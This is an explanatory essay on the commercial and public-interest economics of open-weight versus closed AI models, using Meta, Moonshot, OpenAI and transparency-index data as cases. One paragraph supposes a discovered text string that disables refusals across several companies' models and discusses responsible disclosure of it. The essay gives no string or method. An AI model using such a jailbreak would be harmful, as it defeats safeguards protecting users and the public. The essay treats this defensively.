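# Commercial and Common Interests in AI as Leading Models Become Proprietary

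## What can be shared in AI, and who benefits

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are computer programs whose behaviour is learned mostly from examples. During training, the program adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until it does well at some task. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word of a text, and their developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. Frontier models, meaning the most capable at a given time, are expensive to build, but copying their finished weights costs almost nothing. OpenAI (2024), the company behind ChatGPT, wrote to a US government agency that building such a model costs "on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars or more".

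Companies that train AI models want to recover what they spent. Most frontier developers now sell their models as online services and disclose little about how they built them. Other companies let anyone download the weights, and a few research groups publish nearly everything. What a developer withholds also matters a good deal to people who never buy anything from it, such as researchers, competitors and anyone affected by what its models do.

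### What a developer can release or keep

People often speak of "opening" a model as if it were one act. A developer in fact holds at least six separate things:

- The weights. Anyone who has them, plus a little code to run them, has a working model and can alter it.
- The training code, which is the software that prepared the data and ran the training.
- The training data: the text, images and human-written examples from which the model learned.
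- The methods, or the ideas behind the code, such as the design of the network and the order of the training stages. A paper can pass on a method without a line of software.
- Safety findings, which are results about how a model can cause harm and how to prevent it.
- Records of how the deployed model behaves: what users asked, how the model responded and what went wrong.

A developer can release almost any of these components without the others. It can also be transparent about how it built and tested a model without releasing any part of it. The European Open Source AI Index therefore treats openness as a matter of degree with several components. Its example is Meta, which markets its Llama models as open source but has opened very little except the weights, described there as "the most inscrutable component".

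### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A closed (or proprietary) model is one whose weights stay with its developer. Everyone else uses it through the developer's products or through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. OpenAI's GPT-3, now an old model, set the pattern. When OpenAI (2020) opened its API, customers could send almost any English text and get a continuation back. They could steer the model with a few examples or tune it on their own data, but they could not examine the weights or run the model on other computers. They also could not count on the model staying the same, because OpenAI kept upgrading it. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live and cut off uses such as spam and harassment.

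An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also releases the data and code. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) dates their release to July 27, 2026. A newer version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, followed in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot also published a technical report and three pieces of software that supported K3's training, but its list of what it released, in a statement carried as Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*, does not include training data.

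An outsider can run K3 without Moonshot seeing how it is used, retrain it for a special purpose, build it into a product and keep it for good. Running it does take serious hardware, since at one byte per weight the file would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than any single AI chip holds. But the outsider cannot search the training data for a test question the model answers suspiciously well, trace an odd habit to its origin, or rebuild the model from scratch.

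K3's licence also requires a company that sells third parties access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates exceeds $20 million over any twelve months, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026). The threshold applies to total revenue, not just revenue from K3, so a large cloud provider needs an agreement even if it has only just started hosting the model, while a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from hosting models does not. Internal use is exempt.

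The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also defines open-source AI. Under its definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Weights alone do not qualify, even under a permissive licence. K3 meets neither the licence requirement nor the data requirement.

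Data was the contentious part. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Developers must release data that they can legally reshare. For public data and data sold by third parties, they must say where to get it. They must describe in detail any data that cannot be shared, such as medical records. Some critics wanted to require the release of all training data, arguing that anything less prevents full reproduction and scrutiny. The organisation replied that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from fields like medicine. That reply is fair for building AI, but the critics seem to be right about scrutiny, since nobody can search a description for a particular document.

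Few well-known models clear even the compromise. In trials of the definition, volunteers passed five models or model families, among them Google's T5 and OLMo from Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle; they failed Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral. (Of sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers, none came with the required data recipe.)

In November 2025, Ai2 released OLMo's successor, Olmo 3, with its weights, data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Outsiders can restart training from a checkpoint, swap part of the data and see what changes. Ai2's *Olmo 3* also describes tracing the model's reasoning back to the data and training decisions that produced it. According to the technical paper, *Olmo 3* (2025), the larger base model came within a few points of strong open-weight models of comparable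 size on mathematics and coding. But it has 32 billion weights, and K3 is almost ninety times larger. Newer open-source projects have larger ambitions, judging by the "frontier fleet" of *K2-Horizon* (2026). Others are small on purpose. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from November 30, 2026, offers five small models with 1,707 checkpoints, and the smallest takes about a day to pretrain on one eight-chip server.

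### Rivalry and excludability

Economists classify goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, which is true of a sandwich but not of a theorem. It is excludable if its holder can stop people from using it, for instance until they pay. A public good, such as street lighting, is neither rival nor excludable. A spillover is a benefit or harm to someone other than the party whose action caused it.

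All six items on the list are information, so none is rival. They differ in how easily a developer can keep others from using them. Every model also needs what the table lists in its last row, which is not information.

| Item | Rival? | Excludable? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Yes, while they stay on the developer's servers; after release, only through licence terms |
| Training code | No | As for weights |
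| Training data | No | Partly: anyone can collect public web pages, while contracts, copyright and privacy law guard the rest |
| Methods | No | While secret, unless another team rediscovers them; barely after publication, patents aside |
| Safety findings | No | As for methods |
| Records of deployed behaviour | No | Almost entirely for a closed model; for an open-weight model they lie scattered among its users |
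| Computing time to run a model | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K3 showed both ends of the first scale within two weeks. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling the model because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Each new subscriber left less capacity for the others. A week later, Moonshot had released the weights, which anyone could download without leaving less for others.

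Rivalry in this sense has little to do with commercial rivalry. When a competitor adopts a company's method, the company still has the whole method, but it loses its lead and perhaps the income that came with it. That loss gives the company a reason to make a non-rival good excludable, by keeping it secret or putting it behind a paid interface. Economists call the result a club good. For example, a subscription television channel can add another viewer at no cost, but it scrambles the signal for those who have not paid.

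The price of a closed model covers both computing time, which is rival and which somebody has to pay for in any case, and permission to use what the developer learned. The public loses when charging for permission turns away people who could have used the knowledge without depriving anyone else of it. But the fee may pay for the research, as OpenAI argued for GPT-3, and a developer that can exclude users can also stop abuse. In its 2024 letter, OpenAI described how it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It wrote that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. The company was defending its own line of business, but it is true that a downloaded model sends no records back to its developer.

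Full release has the opposite effect, and its benefits can pass from one group to the next. *SwaFlow* (2026) presents language models of a quite different design, which a separate research group built using Ai2's open training corpus. That group then released 386 saved training states and the exact order of the data, so that a third group can resume any run where it stopped. The corpus licence requires attribution but no payment.

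### Commercial interest and common interest

A developer's commercial interest is whatever raises its income or its value, now or later. The common interest, as used here, is what benefits developers, users and the public together, including people who buy nothing from the developer. Whether these interests conflict depends on the item and on what the developer does with it.

Commercial and common interests coincided in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the technique in 2017, partly to address the safety problem that people often want behaviour they cannot write down as a formula. With this technique, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which output they would prefer, and the main model trains to score well with that predictor. OpenAI later used it on GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023)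 credits the model's post-training with better factuality and closer adherence to desired behaviour, but reports only a slight effect on exam scores. OpenAI's customers got a better product, and because the method was public, other companies could use it to improve their products too.

Some trade secrets have no obvious victim. When OpenAI launched its API, it mentioned "many speed and throughput improvements" to GPT-3 but did not explain them in the announcement. Customers got faster answers, and not knowing how put nobody in more danger. At most, other engineers had to do the modest extra work of finding similar techniques themselves. Moonshot spared them this kind of work when it published FlashKDA, code that speeds up one stage of running its type of model by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.2 on a particular Nvidia chip. Keeping such a secret withholds a benefit but does not leave anyone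 worse off than if the company had never made the discovery.

When a danger affects several companies' models, a company's commercial interest in silence can conflict with the common interest in disclosure. Suppose a company discovers a string of text that switches off refusals in both its own model and its competitors' models. If it repairs its own model and tells no one, its customers are safe, but its competitors' users are still exposed, and so is anyone an attacker might harm with those models. The company may even gain if a competitor has the first public accident.

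Publishing the string would be no better, since attackers could read it too. Under responsible disclosure, a norm in computer security, whoever finds a flaw keeps it from the public for a time so that defenders can repair it. OpenAI's 2024 letter cites the norm with approval. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) also accepts that developers should keep some information back for safety or security, but holds that trust between them requires some openness. Whether sharing a finding like this one serves the common interest therefore depends on who learns of it and when. Open weights make the repair harder, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

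### From published research to paid access, 2015–2023

In the 2010s company laboratories published much of their research. Google and Facebook gave away TensorFlow and PyTorch, software that a large part of the field still uses to build its models. Google researchers also published the Transformer, the network design that GPT models use, and researchers normally posted papers in free online archives. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes openness as the founding principle of modern AI development. OpenAI began in that spirit in December 2015, as a non-profit with $1 billion committed by its backers. OpenAI (2015) promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world. It presented not needing to make a financial return as an advantage. But the promise had a limit from the start. The original announcement, which *OpenAI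 Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the same day, referred to AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2015) quotes the same words, but the version now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, released it in stages, and published all the weights after seeing no significant abuse. That year it also created a profit-making arm to raise capital. GPT-3 followed in June 2020 as a paid service. OpenAI said it was selling access rather than releasing the model because the income would fund its research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and it could withdraw access from people who misused it. That September it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI withheld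 more with GPT-4. Its March 2023 report included test results, the risks OpenAI foresaw, and a demonstration that much smaller training runs could predict part of the model's performance, but left out the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. OpenAI explained the omissions in one sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" without indicating how much each had mattered.

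## Why companies publish or withhold their models

The competitive reason OpenAI gave for withholding details about GPT-4 has a long history in economics. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson argued that private companies pay for so little basic research because they can seldom collect the full value of their discoveries. Other firms learn of the discoveries, build on them and sell the results, and the discoverer gets none of that money. A company deciding whether to fund a project therefore counts only its own share of the benefit.

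Suppose a discovery would cost $50 million to make and would be worth $100 million to society, but competitors would copy it so fast that the company that made it could earn only $20 million from it. Society would have a net gain of $50 million, but no profit-seeking company would do the work. Economists call the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can capture as income appropriability, which here is a fifth. Nelson expected companies with many lines of business to do more basic research than others, because they are more likely to have a use for whatever they discover.

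Kenneth Arrow pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that patents and secrecy let inventors capture more of the value of their discoveries, but do so by keeping other people from using what is already known. The fee for a closed model limits use in the same way. Arrow also noted that information is awkward to sell because buyers cannot judge it until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay.

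### Paid access and distillation

A paid API avoids much of this problem. Customers can try a model on their own work and decide what it is worth to them without ever receiving the weights.

But a competitor can also learn from a model's answers through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The competitor sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce the same answers. This spares it much of the expensive work in the later stages of training, such as paying experts to write good answers or letting the model find them by trial and error. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $20,000.

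The competitor still has to pay for a base model and computing time, and it cannot start until the stronger model is on sale. Its copy will probably be weaker on subjects that the questions did not cover. So distillation shortens the original developer's lead without removing it. Developers can ban the practice in their terms of service, close suspicious accounts, or hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially good training material.

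Distillation has become a political dispute. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of it in 2026, and the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, takes the other side in the company's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he signed in August 2026, which defends the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe".

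If distillation erodes a developer's lead quickly enough, the developer has a commercial reason to use its strongest model only in-house, where competitors can't query it. Zuckerberg writes in his essay that the most dangerous scenario is one in which labs keep powerful models for themselves. The freedom to distil that he defends would add to their incentive to do so.

### What a company gains by giving a model away

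Nelson and Arrow explain why a company would withhold a model, but not why it would spend heavily on one and then let anyone download it. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole studied a similar question about software in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002). Part of their answer was that programmers build a reputation by writing public code that future employers can read. Companies can benefit through complements, which are products that people buy more of when another product gets cheaper, as with ink when printers get cheaper. A company gains by giving away one product if the extra profit on the complement exceeds what it would have earned by selling the first. Lerner and Tirole expected this strategy to appeal most to a company whose product lags behind the leader's, since it would give up little profit.

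The same logic applies to AI models, and a company can gain from publishing them in several ways. Researchers like others to see and use their work, so a laboratory that publishes can hire people who would otherwise go elsewhere. Outside developers improve a released model for free. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the model, released that October, runs on chips from four manufacturers through at least seven software packages that other organisations started. A popular release can also set a standard. Once developers have built their tools around one company's models, that company's next model works with those tools, and its own engineers can use them too.

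Releasing a model also pushes down competitors' prices. Any company with suitable hardware can host an open-weight model, so hosts compete and the price falls towards the cost of computing. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two papers that found open-weight models priced 70 to 90 percent below equally capable closed ones. A company that buys AI services, or fears a competitor's growing income from them, may welcome lower prices even if it earns nothing directly from the model.

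### A worked example

A company that runs a social network might also train language models. If it releases a model, it gives up what it could have earned from exclusive access, minus the cost of computing time. In return, the release may help its other business, for instance through better features that outsiders develop, easier hiring, and cheaper AI.

| Situation | Revenue given up per year | Gain to other business per year | Better choice |
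|---|---|---|---|
| The model is well behind competitors' | $50 million | $200 million | Release |
| The model is the best on the market | $900 million | $300 million | Keep closed |
| The company now sells a much better successor | $85 million | $150 million | Release the old model |
| The successor is only slightly better | $310 million | $150 million | Keep the old model closed |

Few customers would pay for a model that is behind the frontier, so the company loses little by giving it away. Once its model reaches the frontier, the company does better to withhold it. The benefit of release grows, because more people want to build on a better model, but the revenue the company would lose grows much more.

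The last two rows concern the same model after the company has replaced it. On its own, the old model would now earn only $40 million. If the company released it, some customers would use the free old version instead of paying for the new one. If the company loses 5 percent of the successor's $900 million this way, release costs it $85 million in total and still pays. If the two versions are so alike that it loses 30 percent, the total is $310 million and the company should wait. The more each new model improves on the last, the less revenue a company loses by releasing the old one.

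The table leaves out the cost of training because the company has already spent that money when it decides whether to publish. The cost matters earlier, when the company decides whether to train the model. No company would spend $500 million on a model to give away if the gain were $200 million a year and lasted only one year. As training gets more expensive, fewer companies have another business large enough to justify an open frontier model, and the rest need either patrons or paying customers.

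A company cannot take back a model once it is released, so one that does not yet know what its model will earn can also benefit from waiting, even if releasing it looks slightly better today.

### Meta's changes of course

Meta is a good test of this account because it has changed its policy more than once while its main business, advertising, has stayed the same. Its openness began partly by accident. On February 24, 2023, it announced Llama and offered the weights to approved researchers and officials. Björkegren recounts that someone leaked them a week later. Meta first tried to get the copies taken down, but on July 18 it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. The leak had already eliminated much of what Meta could have gained by withholding.

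Meta used Llama 2's licence to guard against particular competitors. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission, and nobody could use the model's outputs to improve a competing language model. The second condition, a ban on distillation, seems inconsistent with Zuckerberg's 2026 essay. Meta had relaxed the ban by July 2024, with Llama 3.1.

That month Zuckerberg set out his reasons in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wanted Meta never to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's rules for phone apps. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run. He also wrote that releasing the model did not undercut Meta's income, because selling access to models was not its business. This almost exactly matches Lerner and Tirole's condition. Doubters gave a less flattering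 explanation, summarised in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024), that Meta had entered the field late and wanted to open it up with a free model. Both explanations can be true, and Lerner and Tirole's theory requires both.

In April 2026 Meta changed course. Its *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced a new model for Meta's own apps, offered API access in "private preview" to selected partners, and said only that the company hoped to open-source later versions. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* noted that it was also Meta's first model without open weights. Meta first sold access to its models with Muse Spark 1.1, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. Selling access was now part of Meta's business, so the main premise of the 2024 letter no longer held.

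The timing fits the worked example only loosely. *Life After Llama* reported that Muse Spark closed much of the gap to the leaders but still fell short in coding and in agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out largely on its own. Meta also withheld the weights before it had much to sell. Fortune (2026) described the model at launch as "primarily an in-house tool", with less outside access than competitors' paid models had. Simply comparing this year's revenue with this year's gain would not have justified withholding the weights. The option to wait is probably a better explanation, because Meta expected stronger successors and a paid service, and it could still open the model later.

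Meta did so within months, releasing Muse Glimmer on August 10, 2026. The model has 30 billion weights and can run on a personal computer. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that allows commercial use. Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta made the model by distilling the larger, closed Muse Spark. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also promised on the day of the release to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, "in coming weeks".

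Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model by the time the company kept its promise to publish the weights. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) dates version 1.3 to September 2. On October 12, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two models that the company described as its most capable yet and offered through its API and its coding product. Three days later, Meta published the 816 billion weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as version 1.2.

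In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that competitors absorb innovations within months, and that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta gave the model away 66 days after the promise, just as that advantage was running out, whether or not it planned the timing. This case is in the third row of the table.

*Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports another explanation from Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work. He said that security and performance are why the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. Caution about misuse would lead to much the same order of releases, since an older model is usually less dangerous than a new one. Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before release. The order of the releases therefore does not show which motive weighed more.

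The licences are also some evidence of commercial motives. Glimmer, a small model that would have earned little, came with almost no conditions. Muse Spark Open came with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", under which "many developers" may use it for free. Such terms can protect Meta's income from large customers, but they do not stop criminals from misusing a downloaded model. Safety may well have influenced when Meta released the weights, but it does not explain why only some users can use the model for free.

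Competitors' releases seem to have mattered too. Zuckerberg's essay appeared two weeks after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3. Nolan describes Meta's return to openness as partly an answer to Chinese models that had come uncomfortably close to the American frontier, and partly a bid for political support. One release can prompt another because once customers can download a strong model from somebody else, a company can't charge as much for its own, so it gives up less by releasing it.

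A company that reaches the frontier and can sell access to its models tends to keep its best current model closed. Its older and smaller models may be open or closed, depending on what competitors are giving away. Industries do not always share freely when they are young and close up as they mature. Meta went from open to closed and then to a mixture. Google and OpenAI mainly sell closed models but have also released open-weight ones, the Gemma family and gpt-oss respectively. In the software industry, Netscape released the source code of its web browser in 1998, when the browser was a mature product losing ground to Microsoft's free one.

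### Chinese developers and Nvidia

Most Chinese developers have been followers, and followers lose little by releasing their models. They also have reasons to release that Meta lacks. Foreign companies that would never send confidential documents to a server in China can run downloaded weights on their own machines, so releasing weights reaches customers that an API could not. US export controls also limit how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy, and releasing weights lets other companies use their own hardware to meet demand that the developers cannot. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away new subscribers to K3.

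Publishing models can also help companies recruit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that a closed model gives only temporary protection, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff's know-how. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and that technical people found it satisfying to see others follow their work. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, so it was under less pressure to earn money from its models. Moonshot is a start-up that needs income, which may be why K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to negotiate an agreement.

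Not all the Chinese companies release their best models. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but in September 2025 it launched Qwen3-Max, its largest at the time, only as a service. Alibaba also rents out cloud computing. Its open models attract developers, and its closed top model gives them a reason to become paying customers. Meta had a similar arrangement a year later. This suggests that a Chinese company's openness depends more on its market position than on its nationality. If so, a Chinese developer that took a clear lead would be as tempted as an American one to withhold its best models.

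Nvidia is in a different position because it sells chips, and models are a complement to them. It designs most of the chips on which AI models run, and it also releases a family of open models called Nemotron, along with much of the training data and instructions for reproducing the training. A company that pays less to license a model has more to spend on computing, and thousands of companies running their own models need many chips. These customers also make Nvidia less dependent on a few giant ones, some of which, like Google, design chips themselves.

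Reaching the frontier would therefore be less likely to change Nvidia's policy than Meta's. Revenue from selling models would have to exceed what open models add to Nvidia's chip sales, which are enormous. But Nvidia has a reason not to compete too hard at the frontier, because the companies that sell closed frontier models are among its largest customers. Its interest in publishing models will probably last, but it may not extend to giving away the best model in the world.

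### Bond yields around open and closed releases

If openness changes who gains from AI, investors might react differently to open and closed releases. Björkegren looked for such a difference in the bond market, because long-term interest rates partly reflect what people expect of the future. Someone who expects either great abundance or human extinction has less reason to save, and when people save less, interest rates should rise. But an earlier study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) had found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around major model releases. Nearly all the models in that study were closed.

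Björkegren added open-weight models, bringing the total to 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. For each one, he tracked bond yields from 15 trading days before the announcement to 15 days after. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open release. Across all 47 releases, the net change was roughly zero. A regression that accounts for overlapping windows and the general trend in yields showed the same pattern, with slightly larger changes.

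Other differences between open and closed models did not seem to explain the contrast. Björkegren found no meaningful difference in the response based on a model's performance, its distance from the frontier or, among open models, whether a Chinese company had made it. Under the theory, the result would mean that investors see open releases as raising the chance of an extreme future, good or bad, and closed ones as lowering it. But he also offers more ordinary explanations. For example, companies that adopt open models may need to borrow for their own computing equipment, which would push yields up.

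There are good reasons not to rely on this result. Interpreting it as causal assumes that release dates are unrelated to anything else that moves bond prices. In some of the tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the prevailing trend, though the fall around closed releases and the gap between the two were clearer. The 47 windows, each 31 trading days long, also fall within less than three years, so an average day is in about two of them. The regression separates the effects of overlapping windows only by assuming that those effects add up.

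Share prices would be a more direct test of appropriability. If a release moves value from the sellers of AI to its users, the sellers' shares should fall. Björkegren found hints of lower returns for US technology companies around open releases, particularly in 2023 and 2024, but the data were too noisy for him to be very confident.

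## How closed the leading models have become

People who say that AI is becoming proprietary can mean that companies rather than universities build the leading models, that developers withhold the weights, that they disclose less about how they built a model, or that most users rely on closed models. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, Meta offered the weights of Llama 4 for download in 2025 but disclosed much less about that model than about Llama 2.

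### Who builds the models and what they release

Companies now build nearly all the models that specialists consider important. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), covers 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, or 91.6 percent, universities built one, and companies and universities built five together. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, which together make up 44 percent of the list.

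"Notable" is a looser term than "frontier". The list comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Its staff hand-pick models that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. They also keep adding older models, so a university model from 2025 could join that year's list once it is widely cited, and the count of one will probably rise. Even with ten more university models, companies would still have built 83 percent of the models on the list.

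Release is more mixed. Developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models through an API, and that number has grown steadily since 2020. The next most common form of release was weights that anyone may use, change and redistribute. The rest had restricted weights, were available only inside a product, were unreleased or had an unclear status. Overall, a large minority of the models were downloadable.

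Developers release training code much less often than weights. Of the 95 models, 80 came without training code and only four came with open-source training code. In 2020, these two groups were about equal in size. Many developers evidently release a model's weights but keep its training code. Even if all 45 API models came without training code, at least 35 of the other 50 did too.

The best models are closed more often than models on the list as a whole. Mozilla reproduces a September 1, 2026, ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis in which the top four models were closed and the next four had open weights. Similarly, Meta sold its newest model and gave away an older one.

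Secrecy has also made the field harder to measure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer report the size of several of their most expensive models. The largest reported models have stayed near one trillion weights for three years, according to Stanford HAI, but this may only reflect which companies still publish the number. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing went into a model from the hardware a company used or the model's test scores, and those estimates have kept rising.

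### What companies disclose

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and several other universities have published since 2023. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people use to build other products. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model and award one point for each sufficient disclosure. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions are about what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing; 30 are about the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 are about how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

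For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) invited companies to submit a report answering every question. For six important companies that did not, they compiled a report from public sources. Two researchers then scored each answer separately, agreeing 89 percent of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then contest its score or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. A company can therefore gain points simply by putting effort into the process.

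The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI summarises the last change as "AI companies grew less transparent this year". That is probably right, but the 17-point fall greatly exaggerates it, because the 2025 edition covered different companies. Only nine companies appear in both years. The published scores and changes are enough to work out roughly how much each step contributed:

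| Companies included | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 companies in 2024 | 58 |
| The nine that returned, in 2024 | About 55 |
| The same nine in 2025 | 49 |
| All 13 companies in 2025 | 41 |

The nine returning companies' scores fell by only five or six points on average, about a third of the headline drop. Roughly half the headline drop came from adding four low-scoring companies: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The remaining three points or so came from losing five companies that had scored well in 2024.

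The researchers also changed the questions, keeping only nine of the 100, adapting 36 from older ones and writing 55 new ones. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing a model's abilities in very general terms, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A few became easier, since companies now had to name only their five largest data sources of each kind. A company that disclosed exactly as much as before could still have lost points, so even the drop of five or six points does not reliably measure how much companies' behaviour changed.

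However, some companies withdrew information, which changes in scoring cannot explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing in 2024 but did not name a supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had reported training a model on 1.2 trillion tokens of text but did not report a figure for its next model.

Some scores also rose sharply while others fell sharply, which the averages don't show. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 well before the company launched the closed Muse Spark, and its main model was open-weight in both years. Meta published a long technical report on Llama 2, which described the kinds of harmful request it trained the model to handle, but it published no such report for Llama 4. It also stopped disclosing the aims of each training stage and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training examples.

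The French company Mistral fell further, from 55 to 18. The researchers scored an open-weight model in 2024 and the closed Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, and Mistral disclosed nothing about the closed model's data, computing or training. Mistral also wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Across all companies, the reports that the researchers compiled scored about half as high as those the companies wrote, partly because companies can reveal things that no outsider could find. Some of Mistral's fall therefore reflects the missing report. But declining to write one is also a way of disclosing less, and it has become common. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 percent of invited companies agreed to take part in 2024 and 30 percent in 2025.

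IBM moved the other way, from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history. It earned every available point for disclosing what went into its model, and reported that its eight-billion-weight Granite 3 model had cost about $10 million. Like Writer and AI21 Labs, the next two highest scorers, IBM sells mainly to businesses. These customers may want to know whether a model's training data could get them into legal trouble, so disclosure helps IBM sell to them. IBM also has less to hide from competitors than a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a frontier model.

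IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but few do when asked what went into their models. The average company earned 9 of the 34 points on those questions, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI earned at most three each. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size or make-up of their training data. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from naming their data, and that companies see their computing as a competitive advantage. Anthropic cited competition and intellectual property as its reasons for leaving 27 questions unanswered. Google said its computing figures could help attackers as well as competitors reconstruct its methods.

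Companies disclosed more about what helps them sell their models. Twelve of the 13 published test results for their model's abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published those results at the time. None disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, so customers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because the questions were in its training data.

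Companies that released their models' weights did not necessarily disclose much else either. The five with open-weight main models averaged 50 points and the eight with closed models averaged 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open-weight models are far better known, each scored lower than OpenAI. The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, so it is too early to know whether a new European requirement to summarise training data has changed the scores.

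### Training data behind open-weight models

The index covers only a few companies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives a wider view of open-weight models by studying downloads from Hugging Face, the main website where developers post them. Several of the researchers work at Hugging Face, which gave them access to its internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

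The website's own records often lack information about training data. The researchers therefore took the 200 most downloaded models of each week, 2,875 different models in all, and paid trained annotators to look up the details. These models made up about half of all downloads. The table gives the share of downloads that went to models with and without disclosed data:

| Training data | 2022 and earlier | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
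|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The last figure in the top row appears in the study's summary as 39 percent, rounded down. Much of the decline probably came from a change in the kind of model people wanted, rather than from developers becoming less open. Before 2023, about three quarters of downloads were of text encoders such as Google's BERT, which turn text into numbers for searching and sorting. These are small research models, many of them trained on well-known public collections. By 2025 encoders made up only a third of downloads, and models that generate text had become much more popular. The training data for text-generating models is worth more to competitors and more likely to prompt a copyright suit.

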